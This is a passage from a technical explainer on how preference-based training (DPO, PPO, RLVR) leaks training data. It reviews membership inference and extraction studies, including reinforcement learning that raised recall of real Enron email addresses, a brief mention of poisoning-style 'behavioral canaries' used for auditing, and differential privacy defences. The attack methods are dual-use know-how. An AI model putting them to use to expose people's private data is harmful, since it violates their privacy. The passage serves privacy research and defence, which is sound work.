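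Even with these assumptions, the theorem doesn't show that overfitting causes a leak. Its right-hand side is always negative, because the logarithm is of a number below 1 and the loss can't be less than zero. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, the theorem guarantees the attacker a membership probability of only slightly less than one half. The attacker assumed one half before looking at the model, so the theorem would hold even if the attacker learned nothing. The measurements themselves and the form of DPO's gradient, which acts directly on the recorded answers, are better reasons to expect more leakage from DPO.

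### Adding pairs that teach discretion

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a company could hide membership by changing the mix of preference data. Their baseline used 1,000 of the Anthropic conversations, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They then added different numbers of the invented pairs that reward withholding an identifier. Members were the pairs that happened to be used in a model's 100 training steps, and non-members came from the same pool, which makes the comparison fair. The figures are average AUROCs over three runs.

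| Privacy pairs added | All pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Privacy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | – |
| 269 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 538 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 1,076 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

With the most privacy pairs, the attack worked as well on the original conversations as it had without any. The overall figure in the first column fell because many of the tested pairs were now privacy pairs, whose membership the attack couldn't detect. A company using this mix would get a better audit score, but Dana's conversation would be as exposed as before.

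The original conversations became harder to detect with fewer privacy pairs, but each subset contained only 17 to 55 members and the results varied between runs. The baseline had never trained on the invented identifiers, which complicates comparing the probabilities each model assigns to them. This difference doesn't affect the membership figures, because each test used pairs from the model's own training pool.

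The DPO result also held for another set of conversations. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reused Feng and colleagues' attack on DPO models trained on OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats. It reports that adding privacy noise during fine-tuning did not sufficiently prevent the attack.

### Looking for changes in behaviour

PREMIA measures how probable the recorded answers have become. That suits DPO, which trains on those answers, but PPO trains the policy on answers it generates itself. The attack's low scores against PPO may partly reflect this mismatch.

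Research on RLVR suggests that this is a real possibility. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect which maths problems a model had practised on. They sampled several answers to each problem from the model before and after RLVR, then measured how much the success rate had risen and how far the probabilities of the trained model's answers had moved. They combined these signals using a small classifier, trained on problems they knew had or had not been used.

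The new attack achieved AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84 across two Qwen models and two training algorithms. Existing attacks that scored a fixed reference answer reached at most 0.59 on the same models. With the threshold set to falsely flag one non-member in a thousand, the new attack found between 7% and 15% of the members.

The trace was strongest on problems from which the model had learned something. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 on problems whose success rate had changed or was between 0% and 100%, but only from 0.49 to 0.55 on problems the model had always solved. In this kind of training, a problem provides no signal for updating the model if all its sampled answers get the same reward. A preference model rarely gives different answers exactly the same score, so ordinary RLHF may leave traces of more of its prompts.

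These results come from a setting that favoured the attacker, who had the earlier version of the model and labelled examples from the same kind of data. A full training run went through the problems 60 times. Liu and colleagues say that the method doesn't carry over directly to subjective preferences, where an outsider can't check whether an answer is right. But measuring how far the probabilities have moved doesn't require such a check, and one of these measurements was the most useful single signal when false alarms had to be rare. If a company reused Dana's prompt for reinforcement learning, an attacker might therefore detect it even though the policy never trained on draft B.

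*Leaky Students* (2026) found something similar in on-policy distillation, where a "student" model writes answers and a "teacher" model guides its training. The student's input excluded the reference answers, much as the policy's input in RLHF excludes the recorded drafts. Attackers could still detect membership across three subject areas, even when they could see only text, without probabilities. The comparison with RLHF is loose, since a teacher typically gives feedback on every token while a preference model gives one score for the whole answer.

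An auditor can also prepare the data in advance. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) draws on data-poisoning research, which has shown that small changes to training data can teach a model to respond to a trigger with a particular behaviour. The auditor makes such changes to private documents and later checks whether the deployed model shows the behaviour. This can reveal that a company used the documents in reinforcement learning, even if the model never repeats their text.

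### Imitation and preference data in one released model

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published all the training data. They closely matched the wording and length of texts that were in the training data with those of texts that weren't. A simple classifier that saw only the texts couldn't tell the two groups apart, so an attack could succeed only by using information from the model.

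| Training data | Average AUROC, nearly all attacks | Average AUROC, stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised: WildChat, real users' conversations | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| DPO: preference data based on WildChat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLVR: school maths problems with worked solutions | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The attacks in *OLMO-DETECT* score single texts, and none compares the two answers in a pair. This may explain why the results appear to contradict Feng and colleagues, with no leakage detected from DPO and a little from imitation. General-purpose attacks of this kind also did poorly on Feng and colleagues' DPO models. OLMo 2's earlier versions are public, so someone could run a pair-level attack with the right reference model. Until someone does, the 0.50 result is weak evidence that DPO doesn't leak.

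The difference between the first two rows is also hard to interpret, because the WildChat texts appeared in the training data twice on average and the DPO texts about once, and the DPO test used only 113 members per model. The high figure for maths is a poor guide to RLVR in general, because curated maths problems were also easy to detect at an earlier training stage. Shi and colleagues conclude that the type of data affects detection more than the training stage does.

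The benchmark also shows that a careless comparison can distort results. Choosing members at random, without matching, changed one attack's AUROC by 0.42 and made some attacks look better and others worse.

### How much would an attacker really learn?

Jebreel and colleagues argue that published results exaggerate the danger. Researchers often attack models that overfit badly, although real developers try to prevent overfitting. They also set the threshold using the target's own training data, which real attackers don't have, and assume that half of the candidate records are members.

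The team tested LiRA under more realistic conditions on image classifiers and a classifier of shopping records. On one image dataset, LiRA identified 10.3% of the training records at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Standard measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%, and starting from a pre-trained model cut it to 0.5%. The records that LiRA flagged with the most confidence also changed considerably when the team repeated the training, so a positive result for one record may be weak evidence that the record was used.

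The assumption about how many candidates are members has a large effect. If a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, the share of positive results that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of members that the attack finds and FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Feng and colleagues report only AUROCs, but one can get a rough idea by assuming that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. The table applies this to their Mistral results, with one candidate in 100 a member and an FPR of 1%.

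| Training | Pair-level AUROC | Members found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.93 | 41% | 29% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.55 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| PPO | 0.52 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Even after DPO, about seven in ten accusations would be wrong, so anyone flagged in a screening of thousands of people could plausibly deny having used the clinic. After PPO, an attacker would learn almost nothing from a positive result.

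Dana's manager, by contrast, is interested in one person and may already suspect something. If the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that Dana uses the clinic's chatbot, a positive result from the DPO attack raises it to 82%. An employer doesn't need proof to treat someone differently. Jebreel and colleagues say that moderate precision weakens the evidence against an individual but doesn't remove the risk.

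The objection also applies less to DPO than their results might suggest. Their strongest protection was starting from a pre-trained model, and every model that Feng and colleagues attacked had already started from one. However, a careful developer might avoid training for three epochs at a high learning rate.

An average measure such as AUROC can also miss a serious leak that affects few people. Even if an attack's AUROC is only 0.52, the policy could reveal almost nothing about most people and clearly expose one in a hundred. In Jebreel and colleagues' tests, a simple attack had a higher AUROC than some versions of LiRA but found far fewer members when false alarms had to be rare. A company that wants to rely on PPO's low figures should therefore also measure how many members an attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate.

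### The preference model

All these attacks target the policy, the model that writes the answers. No published membership attack seems to target the preference model, although it trains on every recorded pair. For preference data, Liu and colleagues' overview of attacks by training stage lists PREMIA, which targets the policy.

Such an attack would be easy to design. An attacker could measure the gap between the winner's score and the loser's, and compare it with the gap in a model that hadn't trained on the pair. Verhoeven and colleagues' measure of memorisation uses a similar comparison, but they didn't turn it into an attack.

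In DPO, $\beta h_\theta$ takes the place of the preference model's score, and PREMIA's pair score measures nearly the same gap. A preference model trained on the same pairs for as long might therefore be about as exposed as the DPO policies, with AUROCs near 0.9. A company that published its preference model, or let outsiders query it for scores, couldn't rely on PPO's low figures for protection.

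## Audits of released models

Two studies of publicly released models give some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning leaks little. In one, a model reproduced questions from its reinforcement learning data word for word. In the other, reinforcement learning on harmless facts made it easier to extract email addresses that the models had memorised long before. Neither study used a preference model trained on users' choices, so neither directly tests what training on those choices leaks. But that method also uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy.

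### Matching by meaning

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (October 2025) audited models whose developers had published the post-training data. They had each model write many questions and answers without giving it any training text, then searched the published data for the closest match to each. The method requires control over the raw input, which users have with open models but normally not with closed chatbots.

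They measured closeness in two ways. The first compares characters, with the same tolerance as Pappu and colleagues' test: a similarity above 0.9, meaning an edit distance below 0.1, counts as memorised. The second uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $u$ is the list for the model's output and $v_i$ is the list for training text $i$, each scaled to length 1, the score is

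$$s = \max_i \; u \cdot v_i$$

Identical texts score 1. The team read examples at different scores and set the threshold for a match at 0.95.

Barbero and colleagues first tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose supervised stage used 939,000 examples. Memorisation looked negligible when they compared characters in 100,000 outputs, but they found much more when they compared meanings in a million outputs. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine out of ten cases, although they don't show how they got that figure.

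The difference depends on what counts as a match. In one output, Emily was 54 inches tall last year and had grown more than her brother, while the training text had 55 inches and her sister. The two texts scored 0.95 for similarity in meaning but only 0.68 for character-level similarity. Another output described the same rounding exercise as a training example with entirely different numbers, and it scored 0.97 for meaning.

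So the tenfold figure is weak evidence of how much personal information leaks. If a model wrote Dana's email with someone else's name and number, the output would probably match by meaning but reveal nothing about her. Matching by meaning could be more useful for catching a paraphrase that still identifies someone.

Barbero and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a competitor could copy valuable training data, and matching by meaning makes sense for that purpose. When they trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples, it performed about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, but clearly worse at following precise instructions.

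The audit also had no control model. The training set had 939,000 examples, many of them variations on the same exercise, so a model that had learned the general style could sometimes come close to one by chance. Even unrelated texts can score high. For example, a question about a film's main character scored 0.80 against an instruction to write a story. To separate memorisation from imitation of style, the team could have searched for matches among similar examples that the model had never trained on.

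Some training examples were much easier to recover than others. The team found that a model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar text appeared in its earlier training data, or if the post-training data contained several versions of the same problem. A private message like Dana's would usually meet neither condition.

### Questions recovered after PPO

The more surprising result came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with seven billion parameters that the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University built to solve maths and logic problems. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*) trained it from the base model Qwen2.5 using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

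In this kind of training, the policy receives the question as input but isn't trained to predict it. Even so, Barbero and colleagues found some training questions reproduced verbatim among 100,000 generated samples. In one sample, the model reproduced a polynomial division problem from its training data and then solved it. The paper doesn't report how many questions they recovered.

The team also compared the probability of each of the 142,770 training questions before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more probable, and some rose a millionfold, from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If these probabilities are the chances of generating such a question in a single sample, then the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 samples rose from one in a million to 63%.

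For this comparison too, the paper gives no figures for similar questions that weren't in the training data, so the increase could partly reflect a general tendency to write maths problems. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) argues that ordinary token probabilities are a poor way to detect which questions a model practised on. That can be true even if some questions become more probable.

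### Why the prompt results differ

Pappu and colleagues found that their policy could reproduce fewer than 0.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts. The two results may not conflict. Half a percent of 142,770 questions is about 714, so Open-Reasoner-Zero could have reproduced hundreds and still stayed below that rate. The experiments also differed in ways that could affect their results.

| | Code completion study | Open-Reasoner-Zero audit |
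|---|---|---|
| Text supplied to the model | 50 tokens of each prompt | No training text |
| Answers examined | The most probable continuation of each prompt | 100,000 random samples |
| Match | Edit distance of at most 0.1, and no match from a control model | Verbatim examples, with no control model |
| KL penalty | 0.005 to 0.5 | None |
| Source of the reward | A preference model | An automatic check of the final answer |
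| Overlap with pre-training | Unlikely, because the prompts used an invented library | Likely, because many questions were public |

The match criterion can't explain the verbatim questions, because they would pass either similarity test. The criterion would matter much more when comparing the code study with the OLMo 2 results.

The number of samples matters because greedy decoding, which the code study used, can miss text that repeated sampling would find. The audit's attacker doesn't know any of the text but can sample 100,000 times, and extracting any question counts as success.

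The lack of a KL penalty may also have contributed. Pappu and colleagues saw more memorised prompts when they weakened the penalty, and Hu and colleagues left it out because their model learned better without it. But the penalty applies to the answers the policy writes, not the questions it is given, so the theoretical cap of $e^{R/\beta}$ limits only how much more probable an answer can become. Any protection the penalty gives to prompts is a side effect of keeping the model close to its starting point.

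The source of the reward probably matters less. A preference model and an automatic check both score an answer the policy has just written, so there is no obvious reason for one to expose prompts more than the other. No study seems to have compared them on the same prompts.

The most plausible explanation for the verbatim questions is that they were also in the pre-training data. Open-Reasoner-Zero's training data came largely from public maths competitions, datasets and forums. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public test set. The model completed 21.2% of the questions exactly, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any questions from a newer set. Qwen2.5 had evidently memorised many public maths questions before reinforcement learning began.

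The length of training also fits this explanation. Hu and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter version for 1,100 main steps of 128 questions each, slightly more than one pass through about 129,000 questions. If the smaller version followed a similar schedule, it trained on each question about once, whereas Pappu and colleagues' policy trained on each prompt 70 times. A starting probability of $10^{-11}$ doesn't rule out earlier memorisation, because a model that rarely begins a particular question unprompted may still complete it easily when given the opening words.

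But Wu and colleagues didn't test Open-Reasoner-Zero's own training questions, so the explanation remains a conjecture. A simple check would be to sample from the base model in the same way and search the output for the same questions.

### How training on answers could reveal questions

Barbero and colleagues say that they don't know what made the questions more probable. In an appendix, they offer what they call "mathematical speculation". Suppose training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to make an answer $A$ more probable after a question $Q$. The logarithm of the question's own probability then changes by approximately

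$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log P(A\mid Q)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log P(Q)$$

This is positive when the parameter change that favours the answer points in roughly the same direction as one that would favour the question. That could easily happen when the two texts share words or subject matter, since the same parameters produce both. The paper doesn't report measuring it.

There may also be a simpler mechanism. Models often restate a question before answering it, and in the polynomial example the model's solution begins by repeating the whole question. If such an answer receives a high reward, PPO makes the policy more likely to repeat the question, at least when answering that same one. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the question easier to extract without the prompt.

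If it does, Pappu and colleagues' low figure may understate the risk for prompts like Dana's, which ask the model to repeat private details.

### Older secrets that resurface

Reinforcement learning can also bring out text that a model memorised earlier in training. When Wu and colleagues trained a maths version of Qwen2.5 with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. Part of the rise came from learning the expected answer format. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised, random rewards did not reliably improve its accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training had helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

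Training on random rewards apparently led models to give correct answers they had memorised, even though the rewards carry no information about those answers. This fits the concern that a few bits of reward could be enough to make a model output a phone number it has almost memorised.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (August 2026) found the same kind of effect with Enron addresses in DeepSeek-V3.1 and two smaller chat models. They used RLVR to train on 1,052 harmless questions about facts such as the birthday of a little-known person. Before and after training, they asked for the addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, using five wordings and ten samples for each. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

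| Model | Share of the 200 addresses recalled | Real addresses listed without a name | Refusals when given a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

Recall rose from 1 to 10 people for the smallest model, from 10 to 27 for the middle one and from 31 to 74 for the largest. The three models come from different families, so size alone may not explain the larger increases in larger models.

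Some models refused less often afterwards, but that can't explain most of their change in recall. For Qwen3-8B, the share of responses that weren't refusals grew by about 40%, while recall grew tenfold. The models also kept their general knowledge, judging by a short multiple-choice test that Zhang and Mireshghallah repeated during training.

The study also checked whether the models were merely guessing more after training. It included 100 invented people with invented addresses, and no model produced any of their addresses. When DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses freely, 82.0% of them were real before training and 82.2% afterwards. If training had simply made it invent more addresses, that share should have fallen.

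These controls are good but not perfect. The decoys combined a few letters of a name with a two-digit number, which makes them harder to guess than many real addresses. Zhang and Mireshghallah removed real addresses that followed six common patterns, but others could still be guessable, such as those containing a nickname. With 50 attempts per person, a model that had become better at trying variations could find some of these without having memorised them. Decoys that resembled the remaining real addresses would have been a stricter test.

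The free lists were partly a response to Luo and colleagues, who argue that cues in the prompt explain much of the reported leakage of personal data. Asking for a list gives the model no names to work from. But the paper doesn't describe removing predictable addresses from the lists, and a model could produce some real ones by combining common names with the usual Enron format. Real recall is the most likely explanation, because the targeted test and the free lists have different weaknesses and both show clear increases.

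The study is also limited to one collection of emails, one kind of personal data, and exact matches. It used a single random seed for training, and its main figures come from the point in training where recall was highest. That choice inflates the result somewhat, especially for Qwen3-8B, where a few addresses make a large difference. The increase of 43 addresses for DeepSeek-V3.1 is much harder to attribute to luck.

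Training also used no KL penalty. Adding one would probably reduce the effect by keeping the model closer to its starting point, but might not prevent it, because the penalty would measure changes only in answers to the factual questions, and the leak appeared in answers to different questions. It is also unclear how much the result depends on the task. Training rewarded the models for recalling rare facts about named people, and an email address is that kind of fact. A preference model that mostly rewarded a friendly tone might have less effect.

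Li and colleagues found with the same emails that supervised training can also bring back text memorised in earlier training. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study of copyrighted novels, as the closest earlier result to their own. The memorisation researcher A. Feder Cooper disputes its headline figures in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026). Cooper argues that matches of five words are too short to prove memorisation; researchers normally require about 50 tokens, or 37 words. The paper also argues that the plot summaries in the prompts may have given away some of the text. Cooper still considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out older training data.

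Zhang and Mireshghallah's study can't meet the 50-token standard because an email address is much shorter than that. A privacy test that ignored everything under 50 tokens would also miss every phone number. The standard exists to rule out coincidence, and a good set of decoys can do that for short secrets.

### Protecting prompts and older secrets

Prompts need protection even though the policy isn't trained to predict them. A company that trains its preference model on Dana's choice should leave the prompt behind that choice out of reinforcement learning, or at least remove names, numbers and other identifying details from it first.

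Secrets that the policy memorised earlier are harder to protect, because each new round of training can make them easier to extract. The company should therefore repeat its extraction tests after each round, using secrets it knows were in the earlier data.

If the company knows which secrets its model has memorised, it can try to train the model to forget them. Li and colleagues report that their method for recovering addresses worked much less well after this unlearning. They also cite earlier work in which further fine-tuning restored information that a model had supposedly forgotten. This is a particular concern if the company releases the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it, because it can't control or test the later training.

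## Methods with a formal privacy guarantee

Dana's choice of draft B suggests that she is keeping her epilepsy from her manager, and a language model can draw such inferences automatically. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave models a prompt, the answer people had preferred and the answer they had rejected, and asked for a one-sentence description of a person who would choose that way. In one example, someone asks whether brownies would be okay for a school cake drive and prefers a plain yes to an answer that adds advice on packaging. The model described a person who values simplicity and dislikes extra detail.

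To score a description, GPT-4o read it along with the prompt and chose which answer the person described would prefer. With descriptions from Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

That figure is weak evidence about real people. The model wrote each description after seeing the choice, so a high score means only that the description captures the difference between the two answers. Balepur and colleagues didn't compare the descriptions with the people who had actually chosen. When they asked the same model to describe someone who would prefer the rejected answer, its accuracy was only about six points lower, so one pair can support a plausible description for either choice. They also told the models to describe general traits and avoid stereotypes, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model could infer someone's race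 or religion.

A long series of choices by one person could reveal much more. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the example of investment advisers whose ratings of a chatbot's recommendations may expose their strategies, tolerance for risk and financial goals. Similarly, if someone keeps preferring answers sympathetic to one political party, that suggests that they support it.

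### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training method that uses some randomness. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

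If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero, the record would have no effect. A small $\delta$, often less than one divided by the number of records, allows rare exceptions.

The guarantee holds against any attack, including those not yet invented. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) shows that the share of members a membership inference attack finds is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its false-alarm rate, plus $\delta$. If the false-alarm rate is one in a thousand and $\delta$ is negligible, the attack can find at most 0.27% of members at $\varepsilon=1$ and 5.5% at $\varepsilon=4$. At $\varepsilon=8$ this limit exceeds 100%, so it does not constrain the attack.

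The definition also limits an attack's AUROC to at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, again ignoring $\delta$. This is 0.73 at $\varepsilon=1$, 0.98 at $\varepsilon=4$ and 0.9997 at $\varepsilon=8$. Researchers often use $\varepsilon=8$ for language models because the models remain useful, and known attacks usually perform well below the limit. At that setting, most of the reassurance comes from the limited success of those attacks, and the formal guarantee adds little.

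The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record.

| What counts as one record | What the guarantee protects in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| The choice, or label | That she preferred draft B |
| The whole pair | Her prompt, both drafts and her choice |
| A prompt used in reinforcement learning | Her prompt and every answer the policy writes to it |
| All of one person's data | Everything she has contributed |

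Protecting only the label would leave Dana's name, number and diagnosis exposed.

When a guarantee protects single records at $\varepsilon$, a person who contributes $k$ records is protected only at $k\varepsilon$. If the company trained on 20 of Dana's chats at $\varepsilon=1$ per chat, her data as a whole would have $\varepsilon=20$, which allows it to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

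Differential privacy also doesn't hide patterns that hold across many people. If most of an epilepsy clinic's patients prefer emails that leave out their condition, a model trained with differential privacy can still learn this, and someone who knows that Dana is a patient can guess that she has the same preference.

### Randomising a choice

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, is the simplest way to protect a single choice. The company records the true choice with probability

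$$p=\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}$$

and the opposite choice otherwise. With $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, or about 1.1, it keeps Dana's choice 75% of the time and flips it 25% of the time. If the record shows draft B, that is three times as likely if she chose B as if she chose A. An observer who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance that she chose B at 75%.

The company can still learn what people prefer overall. Suppose 10,000 people compare the same two drafts, and after the flips 60% of the records show B. If $q$ is the recorded share, the estimate of the true share is

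$$\hat{s}=\frac{q-(1-p)}{2p-1}=\frac{0.60-0.25}{0.50}=0.70$$

The flips roughly double the margin of error, so the company would need about 4.6 times as many people for the same precision.

Preference data rarely contain the same pair thousands of times, so the correction has to go into the loss. Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan did this in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2024). Let $g$ be the score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. In Zhang, Lei and colleagues' version, the loss for one pair is

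$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(g)+(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the true choice, multiplied by $2p-1$. The flips therefore add noise without biasing the scores. For a preference model with linear scores, the bound on the error grows by a factor of $1/(2p-1)$, which is about 2.2 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 1.1 at $\varepsilon=3$. According to Zhang, Lei and colleagues, this is close to the best possible rate when each person makes one choice.

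Randomised response can also run on Dana's own device, which would hide her true choice from the company as well. Her prompt and the drafts would still need other protection.

### Adding noise during training

To protect text as well as choices, a company can use DP-SGD, a private version of ordinary gradient training. At each step, the program draws a random batch of records and computes the gradient $g_i$ for each one separately. It shortens any gradient longer than a set length $C$, which is called clipping. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise to every parameter and updates the model:

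$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the expected batch size, and $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$ is bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. Dana's record can change the sum by at most $C$, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. This targets the cause of memorisation, because hard-to-predict text such as her phone number tends to produce large gradients.

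An accounting program calculates $\varepsilon$ from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of records in each batch. Random batches lower $\varepsilon$ because any given record is absent from most steps. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each step used about 128 of 6,988 records, and 50 steps with $\sigma=0.484$ gave $\varepsilon=8$. Training more parameters adds more noise in total, so most methods here train only small adapters or a single layer.

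Once a private method has produced a model, the same guarantee covers any further use of that model, including further training, publication and unlimited queries, provided nobody uses the private data again. This is called the post-processing rule.

### Why the preference model is a good place for noise

If only the preference model trains on users' data, and the company trains it with DP-SGD, the policy can learn about those users only through the preference model's scores. By the post-processing rule, the policy has the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as the preference model, however long reinforcement learning continues and however much it changes the policy. Unlike the limits on how much more likely an answer can become, this guarantee holds against an attacker who asks unlimited questions, and it would still hold if the company published the preference model.

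Cho and Sun give another reason to put the noise there. The gradient of a policy's log-probability contains a division by the probability itself, so it has no upper limit when an answer is very unlikely. Clipping then distorts training. A preference model can consist of a frozen language model that turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, plus one trainable layer that combines them into a score. If the length of that list is at most $L$, the gradient for a pair satisfies

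$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\rVert\;\le\;2L$$

The company can set $C=2L$, and clipping will never change a gradient.

The guarantee doesn't cover the policy if private data enter it by another path. If the company has already fine-tuned the policy on Dana's email without noise, training the preference model privately can't undo that. Using that policy as the frozen part of the preference model would be a mistake for the same reason. Reusing her prompt in reinforcement learning also breaks the post-processing rule, because the policy's training then uses private data directly.

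The standard privacy proof fails if the preference model is trained normally and noise is added only to the policy's training, as Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. The preference model scores every answer in every batch, so Dana's pair can affect all the gradients at every step. Clipping each prompt's gradient therefore no longer limits her influence to $C$, and sampling batches at random no longer keeps her pair from affecting some of the steps.

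### Noise at all three stages

Wu, Inan and colleagues used noise in supervised fine-tuning, preference model training and PPO. They split the private data into three separate parts, one for each stage, and gave each stage the same $\varepsilon$. If each person contributes to only one part, the whole process has that $\varepsilon$. If someone's data appear in all three, the privacy losses add up.

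PPO normally makes several passes over each batch of newly generated answers, which complicates the privacy accounting, so the researchers made only one pass and used larger batches. They first trained GPT-2 models to write positive film reviews. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the rewards, so this task needed no preference data. At $\varepsilon=4$, the largest model reached an average reward of 3.20, compared with 3.45 for the best model trained without privacy.

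The second task, summarising Reddit posts, used all three stages, with 100,000 posts for supervised training, 179,000 human comparisons and 200,000 posts for PPO. The table gives average scores from a preference model that was trained without noise and used only for evaluation.

| Model | Supervised only, $\varepsilon=1$ | After PPO, $\varepsilon=1$ | Best after PPO, $\varepsilon$ up to 8 | After PPO, no privacy |
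|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.49 |

At $\varepsilon=1$, all three models scored lower after PPO than after supervised training alone. PPO helped at higher values of $\varepsilon$, but the two smaller models still got only about half the score they reached without privacy. Scores didn't rise steadily with $\varepsilon$. GPT-2 Large did better at $\varepsilon=2$ than at $\varepsilon=8$, and the team says that understanding this would take more tuning.

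### Noise in preference training only

Cho and Sun train the preference model on whole pairs with DP-SGD and leave the policy unchanged. At inference, the preference model chooses the best of n answers sampled from the policy (best-of-n). The whole privacy budget therefore goes to one stage, which can use all the private data.

They prove that privacy adds a separate term to the ordinary error. With $d$ trainable parameters, $n$ pairs and a fixed KL penalty, the shortfall from the best possible policy is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

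$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the data halves the first term and quarters the second, so the error added by privacy shrinks faster than the ordinary error. The proof assumes linear scores and a fairly even spread of training pairs.

The test used 40,000 of the Anthropic conversations and a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model with one trainable layer. On unseen pairs, the private preference model scored the human-preferred answer higher 58.9% of the time at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon=2$. Private DPO reached about 52%, and a version that added noise to both the preference model and the policy reached about 53%.

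These figures are not directly comparable. Cho and Sun judged the two alternatives by whether the policy gave the preferred answer a higher total probability, which tends to favour short answers. They report no figure for the same preference model without noise, so it is unclear how much the noise reduced accuracy. They think accuracy changed little between $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=2$ because the frozen model limits it more than the noise does. If so, better features would improve accuracy more than a weaker privacy guarantee would.

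In simulations with known preferences, the method did best under a strong KL penalty. With 1,000 pairs and $\beta=2$, its shortfall was 0.024, compared with 0.270 for private DPO, which ended up worse than its starting policy. With 100 pairs and a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.5$, private DPO did better because the method's policy relied too heavily on inaccurate scores.

In one example from Cho and Sun, a user asks the final system for a company founder's phone number, which doesn't appear in the conversation. The system returned an invented number when it chose from 2 or 4 answers, and a refusal when it chose from 8, 16 or 32. The private preference model had apparently learned that people prefer a refusal here, but it can select a refusal only if the policy generates one.

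### Protecting someone who makes many choices

Randomised response works badly for frequent users. To protect all of a person's $m$ choices at a total of $\varepsilon$, the company has to randomise each one at $\varepsilon/m$. With 50 choices and a total $\varepsilon$ of 8, it would keep each true choice only 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. For large $m$, the error bound grows with the square root of $m$, so collecting more choices from each person makes the result worse.

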